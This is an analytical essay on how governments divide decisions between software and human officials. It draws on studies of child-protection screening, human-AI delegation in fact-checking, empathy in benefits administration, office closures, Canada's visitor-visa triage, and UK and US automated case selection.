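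Without the score, workers in the trial were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate a Black child with a below-average risk than a non-Black child with a similar risk. The gap largely disappeared when workers had the score. But only 170 children in the trial were recorded as Black, and some groups in this comparison had as few as 23 children, so the 60-point figure is very imprecise.

The trial compared social workers who had software with social workers who did not, so it shows that software can improve human decisions. It did not test whether people improve software's decisions, which is mostly what the argument about human review concerns. Testing that would have required letting the score alone determine which families in one group were investigated, which was legally and practically impossible. Grimon and Mills instead estimated how such a rule would have performed, and concluded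 that workers with the score would probably have done better. They also found that the workers' judgement protected Hispanic and low-income families from being investigated more often than others, which might have happened under a rule based on the score.

This conclusion seems likely to be right for the Colorado tool, which has no information about the current allegation and so would be a poor replacement for workers who have it. The conclusion applies less clearly to a program that could also read the allegation. A language model with access to the call notes would have much of the information that made the workers valuable.

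### When to automate, assist or delegate

If people outperform software in some cases and do worse in others, an agency needs a way to tell these cases apart. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, propose one for yes-or-no questions. Let x be the AI's estimate of the probability that the answer is yes. If the estimates are accurate on average, software that always picks the likelier answer will be right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. Let V(x) be the probability that a person who sees the estimate will answer correctly. Software should decide when

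max(x, 1 − x) > V(x)

and a person should decide otherwise. Unlike the fixed cut-off in Chow's rule, this one depends on how well people actually do with the cases they receive.

The researchers measured V(x) in a fact-checking experiment. In July 2024, 1,501 members of the US public each judged whether 30 statements drawn from Wikipedia material were true or false. Participants saw an estimate from GPT-4o, a leading language model at the time, could search the web, and earned more for accurate answers.

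People with the AI's help were right 73.5% of the time, about the same as the 73.3% they would have achieved by always following it. When the AI rated a statement as equally likely to be true or false, people got 62% right, much better than chance. But when it put the probability that a statement was true below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better to follow it. So the best policy was to let the AI decide the statements it was fairly confident about and leave the rest to people.

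Participants went wrong mostly by giving too much weight to their own information. They gave about the right weight to the AI's estimates. When they declared a statement definitely true, it was false 16% of the time. They also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI's estimate was certain than when it was completely uncertain.

A further experiment tested five ways of dividing the work, and the accuracy of each was within 1.6 percentage points of Agarwal and colleagues' predictions. When software handled the high-confidence cases, showing people its estimates for the rest made almost no difference. This is unsurprising, since an estimate close to 50% contains little information. But the estimates helped significantly when people had to decide every case.

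Fact-checking differs from government work in ways that affect where the cut-off should be. The participants were members of the public who spent an average of 47 seconds on each statement and could not question anyone involved. If a benefits official who telephones the claimant is right 95% of the time, regardless of the software's estimate, the agency should automate only the claims on which the software's estimated chance of being right is above 95%. It should set a higher cut-off for refusals if wrongful refusals do more harm than wrongful approvals.

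The method also assumes that a person's accuracy depends only on the probability the AI gives them, not on how the agency selected the case. This assumption might fail in a benefits office if officials who see only doubtful claims become more suspicious. The agency would then have to measure their accuracy again after dividing the work.

### Reviewing better models

Agarwal and colleagues estimated the effect of replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, without rerunning the experiment. They combined the new model's predictions with the original participants' performance. The best policy would still give people a substantial share of the statements, though far fewer than with GPT-4o. It would be only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide everything.

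Earlier findings that people improve accuracy therefore have little bearing on tasks where the person and the model read the same documents. They are more relevant where an official can discover new information. A better model may detect that two payslips contradict each other, but it cannot infer from Nadia's file that her husband has left.

Reviewing also gets harder as models improve, because errors become rarer. An official who checks 40 results a day will see four errors a day if the software is wrong 10% of the time, but only one every five working weeks if it is wrong 0.1% of the time. Staying alert for errors that almost never appear is hard. Review also has less to gain when there are fewer errors to catch, so a few needless changes to correct results can outweigh the errors caught, as the section on costs showed.

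Language models may also be more persuasive than the older tools. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) describes research showing that people are especially likely to skip their own checks when under mental strain, and argues that a model's fluent explanations make its advice more credible. The tools in Pennsylvania and Colorado gave only a number, and De-Arteaga and colleagues thought adding an explanation might have helped screeners notice the missing data, or might have persuaded them not to open the original records.

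An official reviewing a disability claim could face the same choice. Suppose a model summarises 200 pages of medical notes and leaves out the applicant's panic attacks. Links from each sentence of the summary to the relevant page would help the official catch an invented fact, but not the omission. To find that, the official would have to read the notes, search them for likely problems or talk to the applicant.

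### What reviewers need

The clearest advantage a reviewer can have is information that the software lacks. In both child-protection studies, workers knew what the caller had said, which was not in the tool's data. In Pennsylvania, they could also consult the original records, which they had learned to interpret before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether screeners hired later would do as well. An agency could preserve this skill by having new staff decide some cases without software, although this would be slower.

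Reviewers can also mistake old information for new. In an interview with MIT IDE, a research centre on the digital economy, Moehring explained that people fail to allow for the overlap between their own information and the information the AI uses. For example, an official may see a high salary in a claimant's tax records, then see that the software has also flagged the claimant as earning too much. The official may count this as two pieces of evidence, even though the software's result is based only on the same tax records. Moehring suggests training AI to concentrate on information that people are not already using, even if this makes the AI less accurate on its own.

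Reviewers need time to use what they know. Green noted in the *Financial Times* that overseers often have many cases and a tight schedule (Ford School, 2025). In Colorado, the score helped most in cases that the team discussed for at least 15 minutes. The longer discussions may not have caused the benefit, since teams naturally spend longer on difficult cases, but a two-minute review would leave no time for most of what those teams did.

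Reviewers' authority to override the software also matters, as the case of Australia's aged-care assessors shows. Formal permission may not be enough if overriding the software is much more trouble than agreeing with it. Allegheny County required a supervisor's approval only to close a high-scoring case, which made sense if the greater danger was leaving a child in an unsafe home. A benefits agency that required a written justification for every approval against the software's advice, but none for a refusal, would push tired officials towards refusing people. It could avoid this by asking for a short reason for either decision.

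The evidence on feedback is less encouraging. Participants in the fact-checking experiment saw the correct answer after every statement and still trusted themselves too much, although thirty statements may have been too few to learn from. Officials seldom hear from people they have wrongly refused, and they can hardly improve if they never learn which of their decisions were wrong. A regular summary might work better than a result for each case. An official might learn, for instance, that auditors disagreed with a fifth of the decisions she had marked as certain. The audits would have to include some cases in which she accepted the software's result, or she would learn only about her overrides.

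Finally, Green discusses having officials examine a case before they see the software's answer. The Colorado teams did part of this by hearing the allegation before looking up the score. In a stricter version, an official records a provisional decision before seeing the software's result and must give a reason if she changes her mind. This stops her from just copying the software, but each review takes as long as deciding the case from scratch. She may also cling to her first answer, as the overconfident fact-checkers might have. In their experiment, Agarwal and colleagues found that collecting people's own assessments and combining them with the AI's would have added almost nothing once software could decide the cases in which it was confident.

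The agency could instead send a case to a second official when the software and the first official disagree. If each is wrong in 10% of yes-or-no decisions, and their errors are unrelated, they will disagree in 18% of cases and agree on a wrong answer in 1%. But if the software and the first official relied on the same faulty register, they could agree on a wrong answer in nearly 10% of cases, and nobody would check those again.

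## What empathy contributes and whether software can supply it

Correcting software is only one of the things an official can do for a claimant. Ruth, for example, has to renew her housing benefit every year. This year her form arrives late with two pages blank, because her adult son, who lived with her and paid part of the rent, died last month. An empathetic official might do four things:

- notice that something is wrong, since Ruth completed all her earlier forms
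- understand the problem, by ringing her and learning about her son
- communicate care, by saying how sorry they are and not hurrying her
- change the process or the result, by filling in the missing pages with her, accepting the late form and recalculating her benefit without her son's income

Officials often do some of these without the others. Anna, who listened to the widower but could not accept his late claim, did everything except the last. Bram changed the result without showing any sympathy. An official could offer Ruth heartfelt condolences and then calculate her benefit as if her son were still paying rent. To keep her home, Ruth mainly needs the agency to correct her household record, but someone must first find out that it is wrong.

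### Forgiving ordinary mistakes

Ranchordás (2022) argues in *Empathy in the Digital Administrative State* that digital government is losing the human habit of forgiving mistakes. Official forms use difficult language and have short deadlines, so people get them wrong. Officials sometimes used to overlook a first mistake, but software often applies the law regardless of the person's circumstances. Michigan's MiDAS was more likely than a human to treat a small mistake as a sign of fraud. This change most hurts the people who make the most mistakes, such as those who read poorly, have a disability or have just been through a tragedy.

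Ranchordás proposes a duty of "administrative empathy". Before a decision, an agency would have to consider people's different needs when choosing what to automate and how to design its forms. After a decision, it would have to gather relevant information the software had ignored and, in limited circumstances, forgive honest mistakes. She does not want this to produce regular exceptions or a separate form of justice for each person.

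That limit is hard to apply. If 5,000 people a year make the same honest mistake, forgiving all of them amounts to a regular exception. An agency could make forgiveness a rule, as France did with a 2018 law that generally protects people from penalties for a first mistake if they acted in good faith and corrected it. Software can check whether a mistake is someone's first and invite them to correct it. A person may still have to judge good faith, but much of the forgiveness Ranchordás wants could be automatic.

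Beck and Ranchordas (2024), in *Empathy as a Public Value*, argue that governments should treat empathy as a public value that helps them balance general rules against individual circumstances. They connect it with compassion, which includes a desire to relieve suffering, but distinguish it from altruism, the wish to help others. They see empathy in government mainly as a way of behaving, so officials do not have to feel sorry for anyone. This makes the idea more practical, because an agency can't order its staff to feel something but can train them to ask why a page is blank and check whether they do.

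Beck and Ranchordás also explain why a list of vulnerable groups would miss many people who need help. A well-off man may be unable to cope with a form after a difficult divorce, while someone with a learning disability may manage well with a partner's support. Such a list would not have included Ruth last year.

### A right to empathy

Coglianese thinks automation could give the public more human contact. In The Regulatory Review's *Building Empathy Into an Automated State*, he accepts that software may make fairer and more consistent decisions than officials, but worries that a government run this way would lack feeling. US law on fair procedure would do little to prevent this. Its main test weighs the interests at stake, the risk of error and the cost to the government, so a cheap and accurate process could pass even if nobody listened to the claimant.

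He suggests that courts consider a right to human empathy instead of a right to a human decision. Not all human decisions are empathetic, and requiring humans to decide would keep officials' errors and biases. Under his proposal, software could calculate Ruth's benefit while a staff member talked to her about it.

This depends on agencies spending the staff time they save on contact with claimants, which they may not do. Someone who can only listen to Ruth is in Anna's position. Ruth needs someone who can correct her household record and pause the deadline, even if they have no say over the formula. A right to empathy would be worth much more to her if it included these modest powers.

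### Bloom's objection

The psychologist Paul Bloom argues that empathy is a bad guide to treating people fairly. Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026) explain in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* that human empathy is selective, and that people feel it more readily for loved ones than for strangers. Bloom also worries that it favours people who look or sound like us. He cites an experiment by Daniel Batson in which people heard about a seriously ill girl on a waiting list for help. Those asked to imagine her feelings were much more likely to move her up the list, ahead of children who needed help more or had waited longer. An official handing out places in supported housing could make the same mistake.

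One reply is that empathy can guide how officials help people and explain decisions, without deciding who is entitled to what. An official can help Ruth finish her form while the ordinary rules set the amount. This works best when everyone who qualifies gets paid, because helping Ruth then takes nothing from other claimants except some of the official's time.

But help with a claim can affect who gets a benefit. Suppose an official spends 40 minutes with a claimant she likes and 10 with one she finds irritating. If the first leaves with better evidence, the official's sympathies have influenced the result even though she didn't decide either claim. An agency can reduce this risk by offering the same help to everyone who leaves a page of the form blank, and by checking who gets it. The risk matters more when personal help makes a bigger difference to the outcome.

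### When offices close

The best evidence on this comes from the United States, where the Social Security Administration closed 118 local offices from 2000 onwards. Staff in these offices help people apply for disability benefits and collect their records, but do not make the medical decisions. *Who Is Screened Out?* (Deshpande and Li, 2019) compared areas that had just lost their nearest office with areas that would lose theirs more than two years later. The agency did not choose offices at random, but nothing the researchers could observe consistently predicted when an office would close. Applications in the two groups had followed similar trends before the closures.

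Closing an office cut disability applications in the surrounding area by 10% and the number of people who received benefits by 16%. The effects lasted for at least two years. They were largest for people with moderately severe conditions, little education and low earnings.

Awards fell by 16% and applications by only 10%, which suggests that the closures mostly put off people who would have qualified. In an average postal area, there were 3.3 fewer applications and 2.6 fewer awards each quarter. If the closures did not affect the chances of people who still applied, nearly four in five of those put off would have received benefits, compared with roughly half of applicants in general. But some people may have applied without help, sent in weaker evidence and been refused. That would also reduce awards, and it would be another sign that the help mattered.

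Deshpande and Li attribute 54% of the fall in applications to crowding at neighbouring offices, where the average wait rose by 4.8 minutes and processing took 3.4 days longer. Extra driving distance explains only 4%, and other difficulties of switching to a different office explain the rest. Using the government's own standard for who deserves benefits, they estimate that the closures cost society 5.4 times as much as they saved, a net loss of $1.2 billion. The savings exceed the costs only if society wants to support just the most severely disabled people.

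The study cannot separate the effect of a sympathetic manner from that of practical help with a form. Some of the effect may also have been specific to the period, since people could not apply online for one of the two disability programmes until 2017. Indiana's loss of caseworkers also reduced enrolment, but the state changed several things at once, so the effect of empathy is hard to isolate there too.

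Two experiments in France help to separate the effect of information from that of personal help. Castell, Gurgand and colleagues (2025) found in *Take-up of Social Benefits* that jobseekers took up 29% more new benefits when they met social services to check what they could claim and get help applying. An online simulator that gave personalised information about eligibility did not increase take-up. The researchers concluded that the main obstacle was probably the effort of applying, though they could not rule out a lack of information.

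The jobseekers who would have gained most from a meeting were the least likely to attend. J-PAL (2025), a research centre that runs experiments on poverty, reports that an invitation made people more likely to meet a social worker. Adding information about how to apply, or a message meant to reduce stigma, did not increase attendance further. An agency that waits for people to ask for help will therefore miss many of those who need it most, and may have to phone or visit them.

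These results don't prove that the helper has to be human. The simulator told people what they might claim, but an AI agent could fill in the form, request the missing records and submit the application. This would remove much more of the effort, and neither French experiment tested it.

### Whether software can sound caring

Language models are already good at writing sympathetic messages. Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, compared replies by an early-2024 version of GPT-4 with replies by trained crisis-line volunteers. Readers rated the AI 4.08 out of 5 for compassion and the volunteers 3.47. The AI still led when readers knew who had written each reply, but by less than half as much. The comparison may be unfair to the volunteers, who are trained to talk to callers on the telephone. The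 readers were also judging replies to other people's experiences.

In nine studies reported in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 6,282 participants about their own emotional experiences and gave them replies written by an AI. Participants who were told that a human had written the replies found them more empathetic and supportive. According to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*, being told that a human wrote the reply made almost no difference when it mainly showed understanding, but mattered when it shared the person's feelings or expressed care. This makes sense, because a reader can judge understanding from the words alone, but an expression of sympathy means little unless the writer feels it.

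In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026), participants chose whether a human or an AI would reply to them, and always knew which they were getting. Across four studies they chose a human 57–62% of the time, yet they rated the AI's replies as more empathetic and said these made them feel more heard. In the study where people described events from their own lives, the difference in ratings was small, and the human replies came from strangers recruited online. A caseworker who has known Ruth for years might do better.

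Researchers disagree about how much it matters to label writing as AI-generated. Festor and colleagues asked people to rate relationship advice and found that telling them an AI had written it made little difference. They chose the advice that earlier readers thought sounded most human, which may have weakened the effect. They also excluded 288 of the 931 people in their first experiment because they could not correctly recall their instructions. People might also miss a line at the bottom of a government letter saying that AI wrote it.

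People who do notice may also discount messages that an official writes with AI. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, readers found advice labelled as the joint work of a human and AI no more empathetic than advice labelled as AI alone. Both scored about a quarter of a standard deviation below advice labelled as human. Condolences may therefore lose some of their value if an official admits that AI helped to write them. Hiding AI's role would be dishonest and might not work, since Rubin and colleagues found that participants who suspected AI's involvement in a supposedly human reply thought less of it.

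### Tone, understanding and authority

All these experiments measured how empathetic a message seemed. None tested whether the writer had the facts right or gave the writer any power over the reader's income. Suppose the agency that refused Nadia housing benefit used a language model to make its letters kinder. Her letter might read, "We know how hard it must be for you and your husband to manage the rent." A stranger would probably rate this as caring, but Nadia's husband has left, and the letter repeats the mistake that caused the refusal. If the warm tone persuades Nadia that someone has looked at her case properly, she may be less likely to appeal.

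A language model could do better by asking Nadia whether anything had changed at home. If she said that her husband had moved out, it could tell her what evidence to send. Its picture of her situation would then be accurate, or at least accurate enough to be useful. But she would still have no money unless the agency allowed the software to correct her record, or passed the case to someone who could.

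Agencies could safely give software some of this authority. An agency loses little if a model wrongly gives someone two more weeks to send a document, reopens a recent claim or arranges a call from a member of staff. Waiving a large debt under a hardship clause is different, because someone has to weigh competing considerations and answer for the result.

Software may be better than officials at noticing trouble. It can compare every form with the same person's earlier ones and find that Ruth has left two pages blank for the first time. It also doesn't get tired. The Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* describes how people become distracted, impatient and emotionally exhausted, while AI, in the words of the cognitive scientist Desmond Ong, "has learned all the right things to say". But noticing the blank pages helps Ruth only if the agency then rings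 her, and a fraud program could use them as a reason to stop her benefit.

This is also why a friendly government chatbot can be dangerous. *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes, Behaviors* (2026) found that AI empathy can encourage people to reveal sensitive information even when they know the empathy is artificial, and that a few participants assumed an empathetic chatbot protected their privacy better. A claimant might mention that her brother sometimes lends her money, without realising that the agency could count it as income. People can make the same mistake with a friendly official, so in both cases the agency should explain before the conversation starts what it will record and how it may use that information.

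### What people say they want

People seem happier to deal with software when little is at stake. *Balancing Automation and Discretion*, a summary by the AI company OwnYourAI, describes a study in which Saja Aljuneidi and colleagues had 43 people use a simulated government kiosk on behalf of a fictional man. One task was to renew his expired identity card, for which he might have to pay a small fine. The other was to apply for a larger social home so that his son would have a room when visiting, which required an official to use discretion. The kiosk either decided alone, decided subject to a civil servant's approval, or advised a civil servant who decided.

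In interviews, most participants accepted software for the identity card because it was quick. For the housing application, they wanted a person who could understand the man's situation and negotiate. But their ratings of fairness and of willingness to use the kiosk did not differ significantly between the two tasks or the three arrangements. With only 43 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. Participants also often thought the AI was in control when a civil servant had the final say, so an agency may get little credit for human involvement that claimants can't see. Some participants suggested showing the civil servant's name and picture, or offering a video call.

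*People can change, and patterns can be broken* (Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 777 people in the United States about decisions on health insurance, hiring, prison sentences and mortgages. Participants preferred human decisions in three of the four cases, often because they thought a person could consider context and what data cannot capture. Only prison sentencing is a government decision, so the results may not apply to benefits or permits.

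A British experiment compared attitudes to AI in decisions about visas and parking permits. More human involvement tended to make people more willing to accept AI, but they preferred limited human input to wide discretion for parking permits. The University of Exeter's *Human input boosts citizens’ acceptance of AI and perceptions of fairness* reports that participants worried about human bias as well as unfair AI, and that cost and accuracy mattered more to them than human involvement. Someone who says they want a person to decide visas might therefore change their mind if software made far fewer mistakes.

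Most of these surveys were about who should make the decision, so they are weaker evidence of whom people want to talk to. Ruth might happily let software do the sums if a person rang her first. When people have had a real choice, many have given up time for human contact, as most of the Dutch parents seeking compensation seem to have done. In Rubin and colleagues' research, some participants waited just so that a human would read about their experience, though they would get no reply.

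Other people would rather not talk to anyone. In Wenger and colleagues' four studies, between 11% and 26% of participants chose AI most of the time. An agency could ask claimants at the start whether they want to speak to someone, and ring those who, like Ruth, have stopped answering.

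## How staged designs have worked in practice

Supporters of staged designs expect software to clear routine cases quickly and leave officials more time for people such as Nadia and Ruth. To test this, evaluators would need to find out whether routine cases moved faster, whether complex cases got more attention or only waited longer, whether anyone measured errors in both groups, and whether the agency spent its savings on staff. Canada's visitor visas are one of the best-documented examples, but the public evidence covers only the first question, and only in part.

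### Two visitors to Canada

Suppose Mei, a retired teacher in Chengdu who visited Canada four years ago, applies to go again. Arjun, a farmer in Punjab who has never been abroad, applies to attend his sister's wedding in Toronto. Both have told the truth and intend to go home on time.

*Using Machine-Learning to Triage Canada's Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (Nalbandian, 2021) draws on interviews with Canadian public servants to describe the triage system. The system first applies "officer rules" written by experienced visa officers. These rules pick out applicants who are more likely to be ineligible or inadmissible, for example because of a criminal record, and cases that need an extra document, such as a consent letter for a child travelling alone. All of these go straight to an officer.

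The remaining applications go through a second set of rules that software derived from past cases. Meurrens Law's *Artificial Intelligence and Canadian Immigration* explains that the software builds a decision tree, a series of either/or questions about the facts in a file. It tries millions of combinations of facts and keeps those that reliably had the same outcome in past cases. The system then sorts each application into one of three tiers.

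Mei's earlier visit helps to put her in tier 1, the simplest. The software approves her eligibility, which means that she meets the conditions for a visitor visa. An officer still checks that she is admissible, mainly by looking at security and criminal records, and makes the final decision. Arjun has no travel history, so suppose the system puts him in tier 3, the most complex. An officer, not the software, then assesses both his eligibility and his admissibility.

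IRCC introduced the system in 2018 for online applications from China and India, and in January 2022 extended it to all visitor visa applications from outside Canada (IRCC, 2022). The department automates more of the process for the electronic travel authorisation, a permit for travellers who don't need a visa. Software can approve some of these applications without an officer, according to IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department*. This programme is much easier to automate because 99% of applicants were successful in 2018, compared with 70% of visitor visa applicants (IRCC, *PACP*, 2023).

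### Why only officers refuse

An officer may refuse a visitor visa if they are not satisfied that the person will leave Canada on time. This requires a judgement about the person's money, family and reasons for travelling, but the decision tree uses only what is in the data fields. IRCC also wants a trained officer to be accountable for each refusal. A refused applicant can go to the Federal Court, where somebody has to justify the decision.

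The law does not seem to require IRCC to leave refusals to officers. IRCC's *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* (2026), a briefing note for the minister, says the immigration act allows automated systems to make decisions. The visa system is also at level II of Canada's four impact levels, where software may decide without direct human involvement. The practice therefore looks like a policy choice, and the department could reverse it.

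IRCC does not show officers the sorting rules or the software's analysis. This should reduce automation bias, since an officer who knew that Arjun was in tier 3 might start looking for reasons to refuse him. But an officer who has to assess a visitor's eligibility can still work out that the software did not approve it. The department trains officers not to treat this as a reason to refuse.

Lawyer Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed has seen officers mention risk indicators only a handful of times in thousands of refusal files, according to New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa*. This could mean that the separation works or, as she suspects, that risk flags influence officers without being mentioned in the files.

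IRCC runs a separate program that looks for patterns in past cases of confirmed fraud. Staff use these patterns to choose new applications for extra verification. The department does not pass the program's output directly to the officer who decides the case, but an applicant who has to verify more documents may still wait longer.

### What 99% and 87% measure

In the early version that Nalbandian studied, officers rechecked 10% of tier 1 applications each day without knowing that the software had approved them. From launch until February 2020, the officers and the software agreed 99% of the time.

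This is a well-designed check, but it measures only whether officers would have approved the same people. Tier 1 applications resemble ones officers have nearly always approved, so a high rate of agreement is expected. The check can detect wrongful approvals, but not whether officers wrongly refuse people like Arjun. Nalbandian describes no similar test for tiers 2 and 3. IRCC could run one by having two officers independently assess a sample of those files.

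Current information about approval rates by tier is scarce. The rates that Meurrens Law cites stop at 28 January 2020, and officers have since become much stricter. Moving2Canada (2025) reports that the overall approval rate for visitor visas fell from 64% in 2019 to 50% in the first seven months of 2025. In a briefing for a new minister, IRCC (2025) reported that it refused 81% of visa applications from India in December 2024.

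An overall approval rate can hide a large gap between tiers. Suppose 50% of all applicants get a visa, and 30% of applicants are in tier 1, where 99% are approved. Then only 29% of the other applicants are approved. Even an accurate rate for each tier would not show whether the refusals were correct, because the tiers are supposed to contain different kinds of cases. Tier 3 might have a low approval rate because its applications are weak or because officers are too suspicious of them.

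The department's best-known claim is that the system makes assessment 87% faster. The 2022 announcement applied this figure to "routine files". Two months later, IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022), a briefing for a parliamentary committee, applied it only to the eligibility assessment of non-complex files.

Suppose an officer would need 10 minutes to assess Mei's eligibility and 5 to check her admissibility. If "87% faster" means the eligibility assessment takes 87% less time, the total falls from 15 minutes to 6.3, a saving of 58%. If 40% of applicants are like Mei, and the others also take 15 minutes each, the office saves 23% of its working time, which is substantial but well short of 87%. And if Mei's application waits 30 days before an officer opens it, saving nine minutes of work will hardly bring her answer forward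 unless the office also moves her up the queue.

### Are officers spending longer on complex cases?

IRCC says automation lets officers concentrate on complex applications. Mario Bellissimo, an immigration lawyer, told Daily Hive that it has done this and shortened processing times, though he also recognised concerns about fairness. But the department does not appear to have published how many officer hours have moved from simple cases to complex ones, or how long people in each tier wait.

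Ziaie Moayyed cites internal figures suggesting that officers spend an average of less than two minutes on each temporary residence application. Difficult files could get longer reviews, but if half the applications take 30 seconds and the average is two minutes, the other half get three and a half minutes each. That is very little time to read Arjun's bank statements, consider his ties to his farm and family, and judge whether he will go home.

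It is also hard to tell whether the department spent its savings on staff. The 2026 briefing note mentions staff reductions and says they are not linked to AI tools. Even if that is right, a department that cuts jobs for other reasons may have no spare officers for complex cases.

Between 2018 and 2022, IRCC's system sorted online applications from China and India this way, but not those from most other countries. Researchers could have compared how waiting times for complex cases changed in the two groups, using data from before the pandemic, but no public evaluation seems to have done this. The comparison would have had to allow for changes in the number of applications, but it would have been more informative about Arjun's position than the 87% figure is.

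### What applicants wrote online

*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compared the government's impact assessment of the visa system with applicants' own accounts on Reddit. The assessment is mostly a questionnaire, and only nine of its 65 questions about risk ask for a long answer. IRCC rated the system's overall impact as moderate and its effect on people's rights and freedoms as little or none. IRCC also recorded that it tests for bias and logs overrides, but much of the supporting material is not public.

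The department did publish a review by the National Research Council, a government research body. The reviewers praised the decision tree for its transparency and suggested trying more complex models, but IRCC kept the tree because it is easier to explain. According to IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, the review dates from 2018, so it predates Canada's rules on automated decisions and does not cover everything they require.

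None of this helps an applicant work out what went wrong. One Reddit user described a friend who needed a transit visa for a layover of about four hours in Canada. The friend reported having C$1,500 for the stay, and an officer refused him partly because the officer judged his finances insufficient for the purpose of his trip. Other users responded to similar refusals by comparing bank balances and advising each other to show that they owned property.

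Another user was pregnant, with her baby due in November, and wanted her parents to come and help. IRCC had already refused them once, when they applied to visit for the summer, and she was afraid that another refusal would hurt their chances later. A visa the following spring would have come too late for the birth, although the government might regard a refusal as reversible because her parents can apply again.

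Das and colleagues argue persuasively that the impact assessment gives too little weight to waiting. Their claim that the system speeds up simple cases while complex ones continue to wait seems likely from the design, but it is less well supported because they did not measure waiting times.

The study has other serious limits. The researchers collected 3,227 posts from five forums, but only about 5% (around 160) were in the groups of posts specifically about visitor visas. People who post are not representative of applicants, and someone with a refusal or a long delay probably has more reason to write than someone whose visa arrived on time. Deleted posts are missing. The posts also can't show whether software affected a particular case, because the applicants themselves did not know. They are good evidence of what people find confusing, but not that the sorting caused refusals or delays.

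Applicants have little means of finding out. Yameena Ansari, another lawyer, told New Canadian Media that they have no formal way to challenge the triage classification, and that the records they can obtain contain no simple note of whether automated triage played a part. IRCC replied that refused applicants receive written reasons and can ask for reconsideration. Arjun could use that process to challenge a refusal, but not to challenge being placed in a slow queue.

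### Four other designs

Britain and the United States have divided work between software and staff in other ways, but the evidence on the four questions is incomplete in every case.

| Design | Routine cases | Complex or selected cases | Errors measured in both groups? | Savings spent on staff? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian visitor visas | Eligibility checked 87% faster | No published waiting times by tier | Public results only for tier 1 | No published account |
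| UK visa streaming | Lighter checks | More scrutiny, reportedly longer waits | No published comparison | No published account |
| US disability fast track | Decisions within days or weeks | Stay in the ordinary queue | Final decisions sampled, but no full count of missed fast-track cases | No published account |
| UK asylum summaries | 23 minutes saved per case, with no separate figure for routine ones | No separate figure | Summaries checked, but not the final decisions | No published account |
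| UK Universal Credit reviews | Claims not selected continue as normal | Claimants must provide evidence | No published evaluation | No published account |

**UK visa streaming.** From 2015 the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, used a program to rate the risk of visa applications as green, amber or red. An official made every decision, as in Canada. But officials could see the rating, which was based partly on nationality. The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, and Foxglove, a legal campaign group, argued that applicants from countries on a secret list faced more sceptical officials, longer waits and a higher chance of refusal.

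The program shows that extra attention does not necessarily help the applicant. Given an extra hour, an official trying to understand Arjun's situation may discover that his farm gives him every reason to return, while one looking for inconsistencies may find a date that does not match and refuse him.

The campaigners also objected that the system's risk ratings could be self-reinforcing. Suppose 10% of applicants from each of two countries should be refused. Officials check the first country's applications more closely, so they catch 9 of every 10 that should be refused, but only 4 of every 10 from the second. The refusal rates will be 9% and 4%. If the Home Office uses those rates to update its risk list, the first country will look more than twice as risky, although its applicants were no worse.

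The Home Office withdrew the program in August 2020, before the campaigners' case reached a hearing, and promised to redesign the process. It did not accept their allegations, and no court ruled on them. An evaluation could have settled part of the dispute by having officials decide a random sample of applications without seeing the colours.

**The US disability fast track.** The Social Security Administration uses a statistical model to find disability claims that are very likely to succeed and easy to verify. The agency sends these to experienced examiners for a Quick Disability Determination. Examiners can only use the fast track to approve a claim in full. Any other claim goes back to the ordinary process, so a claim selected by mistake should not be hastily refused.

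Routine cases moved faster. The agency reported an average decision time of 11 days when it expanded the scheme from New England to the rest of the country in 2007. By 2024, an ordinary first decision on a disability claim took more than seven months.

Some of this speed may have come from making other claimants wait longer. Suppose 6 of every 100 claims are moved ahead and get an answer 180 days sooner. If every claim takes the same amount of work and the agency hires no extra staff, the other 94 wait about 11 days longer on average. If the fast-tracked claims need only half as much work, the others wait about 6 days longer. This may well be a good trade, since many of the people who move ahead are gravely ill, but an agency should report both the time saved for them and the time added for everyone else.

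The agency samples both approvals and refusals to check their quality, so it knows more about its errors than most agencies do. People whom the software should have fast-tracked but missed are harder to count. A related programme, Compassionate Allowances, searches claims for the names of very severe conditions. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2017 that the software could miss a condition if the claimant misspelled it or described it vaguely.

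**AI summaries for asylum caseworkers.** In a trial published in 2025, the Home Office tested two language-model tools that handle steps in a case and leave the decision to an official. One summarises the transcript of the asylum interview, and the other helps caseworkers search policy information about the applicant's country. The Home Office estimated that the summary tool saved 23 minutes per case and the search tool saved 37.

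The department found that 9% of the interview summaries were inaccurate or lacked references to the transcript, and removed them from the trial. Fewer than half of the caseworkers who used the summaries said the tool gave them the correct information. Some of the faults may have been minor, but a summary can leave out a fact that decides the case.

The evaluation measured time and summary quality, but not whether caseworkers made better or worse asylum decisions. Wrong decisions can also reduce efficiency. If one leads to an appeal that takes officials 20 hours, it cancels the time the summaries save on 52 cases. The headline figures also do not separate simple claims from complex ones. An average saving of 23 minutes could come from a large saving on short interviews and none on long ones, where caseworkers have to check the whole transcript anyway.

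In 2026 Britain's Department for Work and Pensions began a live test of software that selects Universal Credit claims for review. A person then examines each selected claim, usually after asking for evidence such as bank statements. Other claims continue as before, so only the selected claimants bear the burden of review. If they send the evidence late, their payments may be suspended even if their claim was correct.

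No published evaluation yet shows whether the test selects claims accurately or treats groups of claimants fairly. The department's experience with earlier programs is a reason to wait for results from live use. In a pilot of software that selected housing benefit claims, nearly two thirds of the claims it labelled high-risk were wrong. In ordinary use over three years, about one third were, according to figures obtained by Big Brother Watch, a campaign group. The department itself analysed another model, which looks for fraud in requests for advance payments, and found disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. It took comfort that a person makes the final decision, but that person can't undo the burden of being selected.

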